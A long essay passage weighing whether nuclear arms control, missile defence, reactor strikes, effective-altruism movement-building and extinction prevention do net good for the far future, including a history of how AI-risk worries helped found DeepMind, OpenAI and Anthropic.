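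Few countries had energy programmes, so five of the 15 starts could be a disproportionately high share. If countries with energy programmes accounted for a fifth of the years, summed across countries, in which a weapons programme could have started, their yearly rate was twice everyone else's. CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons* cites a similar figure against Miller, that the yearly chance is more than twice as high if an energy programme means having a power reactor in operation or under construction. With so few cases, luck could easily produce such a gap. If energy programmes made no difference and covered a fifth of those years, five or more of the 15 starts would fall among them about one time in six.

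The absolute effect is also small. Fifteen weapons programme starts among roughly 120 countries over 46 years is a rate of about 0.27% per country per year. Doubling that rate would raise a country's chance of starting a programme within 20 years from about 5% to 10%.

More importantly, Miller argues that energy programmes also restrain governments, because they attract monitoring and expose a country to sanctions. South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plutonium plant in the 1970s partly because the United States threatened to withhold support for its power reactors. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Miller's article warns that the United States is losing this influence as its nuclear industry declines. Refusing to share technology could therefore backfire too, if the country bought its reactors from a supplier that imposed fewer conditions. Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right,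 since a research reactor and a few trained physicists provide useful skills without creating an energy industry that sanctions could damage.

### Shields that invite more missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. Missile defence can threaten that ability, even though an interceptor can't destroy a city.

Suppose a country has 200 warheads and expects a surprise attack to destroy 90% of them. It could still retaliate with 20, which is enough to deter almost anyone. Its rival then builds a defence that can stop 20 warheads. The country can restore its deterrent by doubling its arsenal.

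| Situation | Warheads owned | Left after a surprise attack | Get through in retaliation | Get through if it strikes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 200 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Rival can stop 20 | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Country doubles its arsenal | 400 | 40 | 20 | 380 |

In the middle row, the defence is nearly useless against a full attack but perfect against weakened retaliation. A country that expects war in a crisis would have a strong reason to fire first. In the bottom row, deterrence returns to its original level, but almost twice as many warheads could land on the rival as before it built the defence.

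The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was meant to prevent this. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defensive sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site each. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from countries such as North Korea.

President Trump went further in January 2025, when he ordered a shield against attacks by major powers as well. The programme, now called Golden Dome, includes plans for interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles shortly after launch. Trump said in May 2025 that it would cost $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that orbital interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years. The interceptors are expensive because satellites in low orbit keep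 moving, so many are needed to keep a few near a given launch site at all times. An opponent can therefore counter many new satellites with a few new missiles.

China and Russia called the plan "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement. Putin had already presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a gliding warhead as answers to American missile defence in 2018. China's arsenal grew from perhaps 300 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2025. Fear of American defences is one plausible reason, but China may also want to deter the United States from fighting over Taiwan.

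The best evidence for supporters of missile defence is that the United States and Russia continued to reduce their deployed warheads for years after 2002 and agreed on a further cut in 2010. The American system had only 44 ground-based interceptors, far too few to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate. A small defence might also save a city from an accidental launch or a North Korean attack, with little effect on anyone else.

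That evidence supports small defences much better than it supports Golden Dome. Missiles and submarines take decades to develop, so Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare for what an American shield might become. They may build more weapons even if the shield never works, in which case the United States would face a larger threat without gaining any protection.

### Bombing a reactor

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel believed the reactor was part of a secret weapons programme. The Modern War Institute notes that the raid succeeded by Israel's standard, since it destroyed the reactor and any weapons work connected with it.

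In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer concluded from new Iraqi sources that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to make a nuclear weapon. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

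Whether the raid backfired depends on what Iraq would have done otherwise. Saddam Hussein might have started a weapons programme anyway, perhaps using experience gained from a working reactor. But Osirak was under IAEA inspection and French technicians worked there, so it would have been hard to use for weapons without anyone noticing. The raid probably delayed one route to a bomb but made Iraq more determined and harder to monitor.

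Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007 and Syria didn't rebuild it, but one case doesn't show that such strikes work in general. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* accepts that limited strikes can halt a programme temporarily, but warns that countries with advanced nuclear skills may respond by working harder and in secret. The attacker may then overestimate its own safety.

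### Iran since the strikes of 2025

Iran had much more advanced nuclear skills than Iraq did in 1981. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60% before the attack, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. This would be enough for ten weapons if enriched to about 90%. The agency and Western governments believe most of it survived.

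Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the deal after the agency's board passed a resolution against Iran that November (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Three more months of war in 2026 left the agency's overall assessment almost unchanged, Shafaq News reported in June.

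The IAEA has never inspected the enrichment plant that Iran declared to it on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran argues that it can't discuss inspections while the American president threatens to attack its nuclear sites again. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant since the 2025 strikes, most recently in September.

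Iran remains in the NPT, but some of its politicians want to leave. In September 2026, a member of parliament submitted an urgent proposal to withdraw. Another said Iran would stay in, on instructions from senior officials, and should leave only once it had a weapon, Vetogate reported. On 23 November, the head of parliament's national security committee said it would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

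Supporters of the strikes can reply with a strong argument that the damage moved Iran further from a bomb. Before the strikes, Iran already had the 60% uranium, along with working plants that could have enriched it to weapons grade within weeks. Iranian officials say the damage has stopped enrichment, which would leave Iran with uranium but no working plants.

But if Iran has a small hidden plant, it may be closer to a bomb than outsiders think, and it now has more reason to want one. The strikes reduced what Iran could do at its known sites, but they also left outsiders knowing less about the rest. Historians needed Iraqi sources and several decades to judge the Osirak raid, and it may take as long to judge the strikes on Iran with confidence.

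### Fewer weapons and more wars

Reducing nuclear arsenals avoids the provocation of building missile defences or bombing a reactor, but it could still make war more likely. In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons, each may feel freer to fight with conventional ones. Arms control that makes the nuclear balance safer could therefore encourage smaller wars, any of which might still escalate.

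Suppose two rivals have a 2% chance each year of fighting a conventional war, and such a war has a 10% chance of turning nuclear. The yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.2%. An agreement that halves the chance of escalation would cut this to 0.1%. But if the rivals felt safer and fought twice as often, the chance of nuclear war would return to 0.2%, with twice as many conventional wars.

The usual example is the Kargil war of 1999, which began after Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before. In a 2009 statistical study, Robert Rauchhaus found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were much less likely than other pairs to fight a major war but more likely to have smaller clashes, as the paradox predicts. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question in 2015 with methods they considered more suitable, and found no significant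 difference in either kind of conflict. Neither result is very secure, because there have been few pairs of nuclear-armed states.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the modern theory of deterrence, had a different worry about abolishing nuclear weapons. His paper *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009) argues that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", because countries would still know how to make the weapons and would keep plans to rebuild them at short notice. If war seemed close, each government would fear that its rival had already started rebuilding. The first to finish a few bombs could threaten the others or destroy their factories, so every government would have to hurry.

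Advocates of abolition answer that rebuilding would take weeks or months, whereas a president today may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. A false alarm couldn't start a nuclear war if nobody had missiles ready to launch. The writer Jonathan Schell argued in the 1980s that the ability to rebuild would deter cheating, since a country that broke the ban would soon face rearmed opponents.

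Schelling's argument also applies only when arsenals are near zero. A country with several hundred well-hidden warheads has no need to hurry in a crisis. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 now without causing a race to rearm.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not (The Signal's *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires* (2026)). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but kept to the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*.

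Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty ended without an American response (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty that included China. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations, argued in *New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits* (2026) for keeping the limits in the meantime.

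The critics' case against the treaty also depends on how an opponent responds. China expanded its arsenal while the limits were in force, and they argue that it may find it easier to catch up if the United States keeps its numbers fixed. The United States might then have too few weapons to deter China and Russia together. However, China never signed the treaty, so its expansion shows only that the treaty failed to restrain a country outside it. Nobody has shown that China would have built fewer weapons if the United States had built more, and it seems at least as likely that China would have built more too.

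*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses February reports of an informal understanding that the United States and Russia would avoid drastic steps for six months while they talked. In July, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, who had an obvious interest in blaming the Americans, said the United States had not announced an increase in warheads but was ready to put stored ones back on its missiles, according to Vesti. By August there was no dialogue, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In September, the Kremlin said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

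Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and did not commit to reducing their arsenals, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. China has long refused formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

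The end of the limits may eventually show how much they mattered, but they ended less than a year ago, so it is too early to tell. Even a rapid build-up would be hard to interpret, because Golden Dome, China's expansion and the war in Ukraine also give governments reasons to build more weapons.

### From fewer wars to a better future

Nobody can measure the chance of nuclear war precisely enough to know whether a treaty has lowered it. If the chance had been 3.6% every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a one in twenty chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. The absence of nuclear war since then is also what one would expect if the yearly chance were close to zero, and it isn't enough evidence to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.8%.

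Even if someone could prove that a treaty had cut the risk of nuclear war by a fifth, a skeptic would still not know whether the treaty was good for the far future. Most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors, so their long-run effects depend on what the survivors would build and what would have happened without the war. A war might leave harsher governments in charge for centuries, but it might also delay dangerous AI and make people more careful with it. Nobody has shown skill at forecasting politics anywhere near as far ahead as these effects reach. The value of preventing a war that would kill everyone depends on whether human survival is good on balance.

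In DiGiovanni's four-outcome model, preventing a war that destroys civilisation can do good or harm, depending on the value of "everything else", because it moves probability from that outcome to the other three. In his middle pair of estimates, rogue AI is worth 0, benevolent humans 0.6 and malevolent humans −0.1. If a treaty moves one percentage point and divides it equally among these three, the gain is 0.01 × (0 + 0.6 − 0.1) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0017. If "everything else" is worth 0.5, as in that pair, the loss is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the treaty does harm. If "everything else" is worth 0, the treaty does good.

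Many people find this standard of proof excessive. In 2022, Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight. If the skeptic is right, nobody can say that such a war would make the far future worse. Critics think it is more reasonable to doubt the skeptic's argument than to doubt that the war would be a disaster for the future. They also point out that it is easy to invent a story in which war turns out well, and they want a reason to give such a story serious weight.

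The skeptic can agree that a nuclear war that killed five billion people would be terrible, and that this is reason enough to support arms control for the sake of people alive today. But the skeptic denies that future generations add a reliable further reason. This disagreement matters when a donor has to choose between arms control and a charity that is already saving lives.

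## Building a movement around existential risk

A donor who can't tell whether arms control or virus hunting does good might prefer to pay to recruit people who will work that out later. Recruiting doesn't seem to commit anyone to a particular project, because if one plan looks harmful, the people and money can go to a better one. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports student groups and runs conferences partly for this reason. It believes the world's most pressing problems need more talented people, though it admits that growth carries risks.

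The argument assumes that recruits will keep an open mind and stay roughly within the movement's control. But someone who becomes convinced that a technology will decide humanity's future may build it. In that case, the warning would be an attention hazard, like the American warnings that encouraged al-Qaeda to look into anthrax.

### How worry about AI helped to start AI companies

In 2010, the founders of DeepMind needed money, and few investors took human-level AI seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about powerful AI, introduced them to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, according to DT Next. Thiel was also an early funder of Yudkowsky's own organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He invested about $2.25 million in DeepMind, Business Insider reports. Yudkowsky's introduction was only part of the reason he invested. DeepMind's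 Demis Hassabis had also spent a year preparing to win Thiel over by talking about chess.

In 2014, Elon Musk tried to buy DeepMind, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity. DeepMind sold itself to Google instead, mainly because Google credibly promised enough computing power. Fear of Google's control over AI then helped to create OpenAI, DeepMind's main rival. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the founders' messages. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. A month later, he proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". Musk explained in 2016 that they had created OpenAI to keep any one company or person from controlling AI.

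OpenAI competed with DeepMind for staff from the start. On the day it launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later, Musk wrote that without the best people in the world they would "get whipped by Deepmind".

In February 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai" (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023).

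Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk says they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Some of Anthropic's early money came from people worried about existential risk. Jaan Tallinn, who had co-founded a research centre on the subject at Cambridge, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million.

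Anthropic, a third company founded out of concern for safety, seems to have sped up the race. According to *Book review*, a discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Hassabis, who had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single careful team, told Mallaby "This is wartime" five months after ChatGPT's release.

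In an interview with The Economist, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), Musk said that creating OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintended "knock-on effects that accelerated AI".

Altman and Musk are not neutral witnesses. Altman was taunting a critic, and Musk owns a rival company and has sued OpenAI. The emails are better evidence because the founders wrote them before anyone was assigning blame. They show that concern about dangerous AI was one motive for starting OpenAI, though the founders also wanted to beat Google.

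### Whether the companies would have appeared anyway

Large technology companies were interested in AI before OpenAI began. Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did. Thiel stopped investing in DeepMind in late 2012, partly because he thought AI had become too mainstream. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable. His reviewer is unconvinced and thinks Altman and Musk set off the race for reasons that had little to do with outside pressure such as competition from China.

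If the race was inevitable, it may have been better for people who worried about safety to take part. OpenAI has published a 2015 email in which Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. DeepMind's founders pressed Google for an ethics and safety board. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

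These examples show that the founders' beliefs affected what their companies did, but they are weaker evidence that those beliefs made the world safer. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) reports that when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, its rivals accepted them. A careful company can also improve its own conduct and still lead others to develop AI faster.

An example with invented numbers shows what a full answer would require. As in the earlier example about a pause, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careful developer leads and 40% if a careless one does. If the movement's influence gives the careful developer an 80% chance of leading, the total risk is 16%. Without the movement, suppose that chance would have been 50%. The risk would then have been

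0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

On these figures, the movement did good unless it also brought dangerous AI forward. Suppose the world would have had several more years to prepare without it, and those years would have reduced both developers' risks by the same proportion. The movement did harm if that reduction would have exceeded 36%, since 25% × 0.64 = 16%.

Extra years might have achieved little without the movement, because it supplied many of the people who would have used them for safety research. But governments and ordinary computer scientists might have taken up the problem instead. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement, and a reasonable person could put the reduction well above or well below 36%.

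The answer matters more as AI progress gets faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

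So a company that grew out of concern about AI now has a large influence on how fast AI improves. This makes the company's effect larger, but it's still unclear whether that effect is good or bad. Anthropic's speed may keep less careful companies from leading, or it may leave everyone with less time. The company also made METR withhold most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could accelerate other developers.

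### The collapse of FTX

The movement's worst financial scandal began with an attempt to raise money for good causes. In 2012, MacAskill encouraged Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, to consider "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate. Bankman-Fried later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of effective altruism's largest donors. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic.

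FTX collapsed in November 2022, after Bankman-Fried had secretly used customers' deposits to support his trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud. In 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. The bankruptcy estate later recovered enough money, partly by selling its Anthropic shares, to repay most customers what their accounts were worth in dollars when FTX collapsed, with interest. Customers still went years without their money and missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices.

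The collapse hurt the movement's reputation among its own members, though less than one might expect. Rethink Priorities, a research group, worked with CEA to survey them in December 2022. About half said the crisis had given them concerns about the community and its norms, its central organisations or their leaders. Average satisfaction fell by a small but statistically significant amount, from 7.26 out of 10 in 2020 to 6.95 among people who answered the movement's regular survey after the collapse.

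Trust did not recover quickly. In early 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* found slightly less trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, than just after the collapse. About 46% of respondents wanted the movement to change more in response to FTX, while 26% disagreed, and 41% thought it had a leadership vacuum. These surveys probably understate the damage, because people who left in disgust were less likely to answer.

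Outside the movement, few people seem to associate effective altruism with FTX. In one survey of the public, 233 people had come across effective altruism, and only 18 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked about it. This is reassuring about the general public, but officials, journalists and potential donors probably followed the story more closely.

Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) report in *CEA is growing again* that engagement with CEA's programmes rose by 20% to 25% in 2025. This followed two years of moderate decline, including 2024, when CEA chose not to pursue growth. A 25% rise would make up for two annual falls of about 10%. These are CEA's own figures, and attendance is only a rough guide to influence, but they suggest that FTX's collapse did not permanently stop the movement from recruiting.

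It is much harder to say how much of the fraud to blame on the movement. Bankman-Fried might have become a trader and stolen from his customers even if he had had no interest in charity. But effective altruists gave him a reason to seek enormous wealth, and some worked for his trading firm or lent it money in its early days.

For a strong longtermist, the measured losses also barely affect the total. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion of well-targeted AI safety spending does as much good as saving a billion lives, and no plausible estimate of the harm to FTX's customers comes close to that. The long-run effects of the scandal on AI policy, or of FTX's investment in Anthropic, could easily matter more than the customers' losses, and nobody knows whether those effects are good.

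That arithmetic is dangerous if someone concludes from it that the benefits of theft outweigh the harm. Leading effective altruists condemned the fraud, and had argued long before it that people should not do serious harm for the sake of a greater good. But a growing movement can't ensure that everyone who accepts the arithmetic also accepts this restriction.

### Dilution, shared mistakes and polarisation

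Ideas can lose their qualifications as they spread. Yudkowsky worried that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent AI, regardless of who built it. OpenAI's founders, when they started the company, were at least as worried that the wrong company would control such an AI, so building it first looked like a solution. Commercial pressure then weakened their ideals further. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in 2026 that he had agreed with its original promise to work free from the need for financial returns. He also acknowledged that his stake in its for-profit arm might be worth more than $20 billion.

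Even if a movement stays true to its ideas, its members may all make the same mistake. Suppose they fund 100 equally large projects, each with a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. If the projects succeed or fail independently, there is less than a 2% chance that the harmful ones outnumber the good ones. But if they all depend on the same assumption about AI, there is a 40% chance that every project does harm.

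The expected value is 20 units in both cases, so shared mistakes alone don't make a movement's expected value negative or its sign unclear. They do make the worst result much more likely, and errors harder to notice, because nobody has a successful alternative to compare against. The danger is greater when a few donors provide most of the money. CEA wants more varied funding for effective altruism, and FTX's collapse showed how much damage the loss of one donor could do.

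A movement can also turn a technical question into a political one. In *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, Lichtenberg (2023) described the investor Marc Andreessen's fury at AI "doomers". Andreessen's firm later helped fund the campaign against AI regulation. Thiel, who once funded Yudkowsky's work, has since said that "regulating AI hastens the antichrist", according to the New Statesman (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the apocalyptic warnings themselves dangerous.

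Some of these people had a financial interest in opposing regulation and might have opposed it even without a movement to attack. Still, a legislator who sees AI safety as a rival faction's cause may reject even modest rules. Donors could avoid some of this opposition by saving their money or funding research without publicity, but then fewer people would hear the warning.

### Whether anyone foresaw the attention hazard

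Skeptics cite the origins of the AI companies as evidence of unawareness. In their view, people who warned about AI thought they were clearly helping and did not conceive of how their warnings might backfire. If so, today's movement builders may be missing something equally important.

Ben West, a longtime effective altruist, disputes this history in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online discussion of DiGiovanni's work. He points out that Bostrom had named attention hazards by 2011, and remembers someone telling him at a 2015 conference that MIRI did net harm for this reason. He thinks people knew about the risk but misjudged its size. He adds that effective altruists today mostly discuss more precise versions of what they discussed in 2016, which suggests that completely new considerations are rare.

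The OpenAI emails support West and suggest that the founders had thought about how their project might backfire. In January 2016, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, replied that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, openness could help someone unscrupulous. He added that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

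DiGiovanni answers that people knew of such dangers only in outline, and gave them too little weight because they had not pictured specifically how the dangers could arise. The same emails also partly support him, because the warning was about giving away research, whereas the harm critics now stress came largely from competition over commercial products, including a chatbot that OpenAI rushed out because of a rumour.

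But nobody foresees exactly how a plan will fail, so on DiGiovanni's reading almost any mistake could count as unawareness. A forecaster can sensibly estimate the chance of a car crash without knowing exactly how it will happen, because crashes are common enough to count. But in 2015 nobody had a comparable record of earlier movements to warn about AI. West's account is therefore only limited reassurance for movement builders, because even if they have already thought of the main dangers, they have no such record to help them judge how much weight each one deserves.

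## Preventing human extinction when the value of the future is unknown

Even an intervention certain to reduce the risk of human extinction would improve the far future only if a future with people is better than one without them. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates assume that future people will, on average, have lives well worth living. Anthis, in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, argues that longtermists should move some resources away from preventing extinction if they have overestimated the value of survival. As with nuclear war, the dispute is only about the far future, since the deaths of people alive today are reason enough to prevent extinction.

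### The probability at which the sign flips

Suppose that survival leads either to a good future worth +100 or to a bad one worth −60, and that an empty universe is worth 0. If the probability of the good future is p, the expected value of survival is

100p − 60(1 − p) = 160p − 60.

The expected value of survival is zero when p is 37.5%, +36 when p is 60%, +20 when it is 50% and −12 when it is 30%. Under the maximality rule, someone who finds every probability from 30% to 60% reasonable can't say that survival is better than extinction for the far future.

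The answer also depends on how much weight suffering gets. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that bads such as suffering should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness. If the good future contained only happiness and the bad one only suffering, and the −60 did not yet include this weight, the sign would flip at 71% with a weight of 4 and at 86% with a weight of 10.

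Moreover, the worlds in which preventing a catastrophe makes the difference may be worse than average. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in a well-run world and 38% in a badly run one, so 95% of catastrophes happen in badly run worlds. Now suppose that a well-run world has a 70% chance of a good future, worth +100, and a badly run one has a 30% chance, with a bad future worth −60 in either case. The average chance of a good future is 50%, which makes survival look worth +20. But in the worlds that prevention would save, the chance is only 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 32%, so survival there is worth −8.8.

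Forethought accepts that the link could sometimes be reversed, with a higher risk of catastrophe accompanying a more valuable future if the catastrophe is avoided. If computers can do much more than people realise, for example, an AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids one could also contain more value.

### Animals and digital minds

Farmed animals probably make the future worse. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, by Brauner and Grosse-Holz, is the fullest defence of preventing extinction, and it concedes that most farmed animals live on factory farms and probably have lives not worth living. Farmed fish alone outnumber people by about 13 to one. People may give up farming animals as their moral concern widens or as meat substitutes get cheaper, but meat consumption per person has grown for more than 50 years.

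Wild animals could matter more, because insects and spiders outnumber people by at least 100 million to one. Most small animals die a painful death soon after birth, so their average welfare may be negative. If it is, people would do harm by taking wildlife to other planets, but may do good by shrinking wild populations on Earth.

The size of this effect depends on how much an insect counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which a civilisation like today's spreads through space. Total welfare was positive when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative when they used the square root of that number. With the square root, a creature with a millionth of a human's neurons counts for a thousandth of a human instead of a millionth. Nobody knows which weighting, if either, is right.

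Conscious computer programs, if they are possible, could outnumber all of these animals. Their owners might use them as workers, research subjects or entertainment and ignore their welfare. But evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, and designers would not have to copy that. Designers might also prefer digital workers to be happy. Digital minds could therefore make the future far better or far worse, and we cannot infer from our experience with animals what digital lives would be like by default.

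### Moral progress and large-scale cruelty

The history of human welfare is a reason for optimism. People live longer than they used to, fewer children die of infectious diseases, and many societies have extended moral concern to groups they once excluded. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, doubts that this record is enough to predict a good future. Once animals are included, total welfare may not have risen. People also judge the past by values they inherited from it, so their view that morality has improved is hard to trust.

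Moral progress could also stop. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that values have changed partly because each generation dies and the next doesn't inherit all its views. If people could live indefinitely, or choose their successors' values, they might preserve today's mistakes for as long as civilisation lasts.

The possibility of future cruelty and conflict makes human survival look less valuable. A sadistic ruler with advanced technology could create vast numbers of suffering minds, and a government might threaten to do the same to blackmail a rival. Such futures may be unlikely, but they could be bad enough to outweigh many pleasant ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a civilisation which avoided extinction long enough to settle space would probably be good at cooperating. Cooperation would make war less likely, but it would not rule out a sadistic ruler, because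 a dictatorship can also be well coordinated.

### Other civilisations

Others might settle space if humans died out. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than 50%, provided most other mammals survived. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If both chances are 50% and independent, the chance that someone else would take humanity's place is 75%.

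If an equally good alien civilization would take humanity's place after extinction, humanity's survival is worth 75% less than it seemed, but this doesn't change whether survival is good or bad. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* concludes that preventing extinction from nuclear war or pandemics would then have much less longtermist value.

The value of whatever would replace humanity can change whether preventing extinction is good or bad for the far future. At p = 50%, human survival is worth +20, so extinction would be better if a replacement had a 75% chance of appearing and would be worth more than about 27. At p = 30%, human survival is worth −12. If a replacement had the same 75% chance of appearing but would be worth −20, extinction would have an expected value of −15, so even someone who expects humanity's future to be bad should prefer that humanity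 survive.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humanity's descendants to share more of our considered values than aliens or another species would. In *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler (2025) sees reasons on both sides. Aliens able to take over our region of space might be wiser than humans, but the civilisations that spread fastest may care least about the suffering they cause.

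### The axiological cluelessness model

Kruus calls ignorance about whether the far future will be good or bad overall "axiological cluelessness". In its strong form, people know nothing about this, so they should treat good and bad futures as equally likely. In its weak form, they know something, but are uncertain enough that it should affect their decisions. Kruus defends the strong form mainly by pointing out that forecasts in many fields become unreliable within decades. He also cites the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because predicting a discovery would require having already made it.

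To see how this affects a donor's choice, Kruus adapts Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate for biosecurity. The cost of saving a year of life is

C ÷ (N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion cost of the programme, N is the number of biological extinctions expected this century, L is the number of life-years lost in an extinction, and R is the 1% reduction in risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie set L at 10¹⁶, or ten billion people on Earth for a million years. Their six estimates range from $0.125 to $1,600 per life-year. GiveWell's top health charities save one for about $100.

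Under strong cluelessness, the far future has an expected value of zero, and only the people alive today count. If extinction took 50 years of life from each of eight billion people, the loss would be 4 × 10¹¹ life-years, 25,000 times smaller than the earlier estimate. Kruus concludes that biosecurity is then usually a worse way to save lives than the health charities.

For the weak form, Kruus models 100 possible futures, from one in which every life-year is worth living to one in which none is. He starts by treating them as equally likely, then shifts probability towards the good half. He reports that a 50.1% chance of a mostly good future would be enough to make biosecurity cheaper than $100 per life-year on four of the six estimates.

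That result is wrong because the calculations for both forms leave out the 1% reduction in risk. In this model, the expected benefit is (p − 0.5) × 10¹⁶ life-years, so when p is 50.1%, the benefit is a thousandth of the original and every cost per life-year is a thousand times higher. With the 1% included, the costs per life-year are roughly as follows.

| Original estimate | Far future worth zero | 50.1% chance of a mostly good future | 81% chance |
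|---|---|---|---|
| $0.125 | $3,100 | $125 | $0.40 |
| $5 | $125,000 | $5,000 | $16 |
| $18 | $450,000 | $18,000 | $58 |
| $31 | $775,000 | $31,000 | $100 |
| $50 | $1.25 million | $50,000 | $160 |
| $1,600 | $40 million | $1.6 million | $5,200 |

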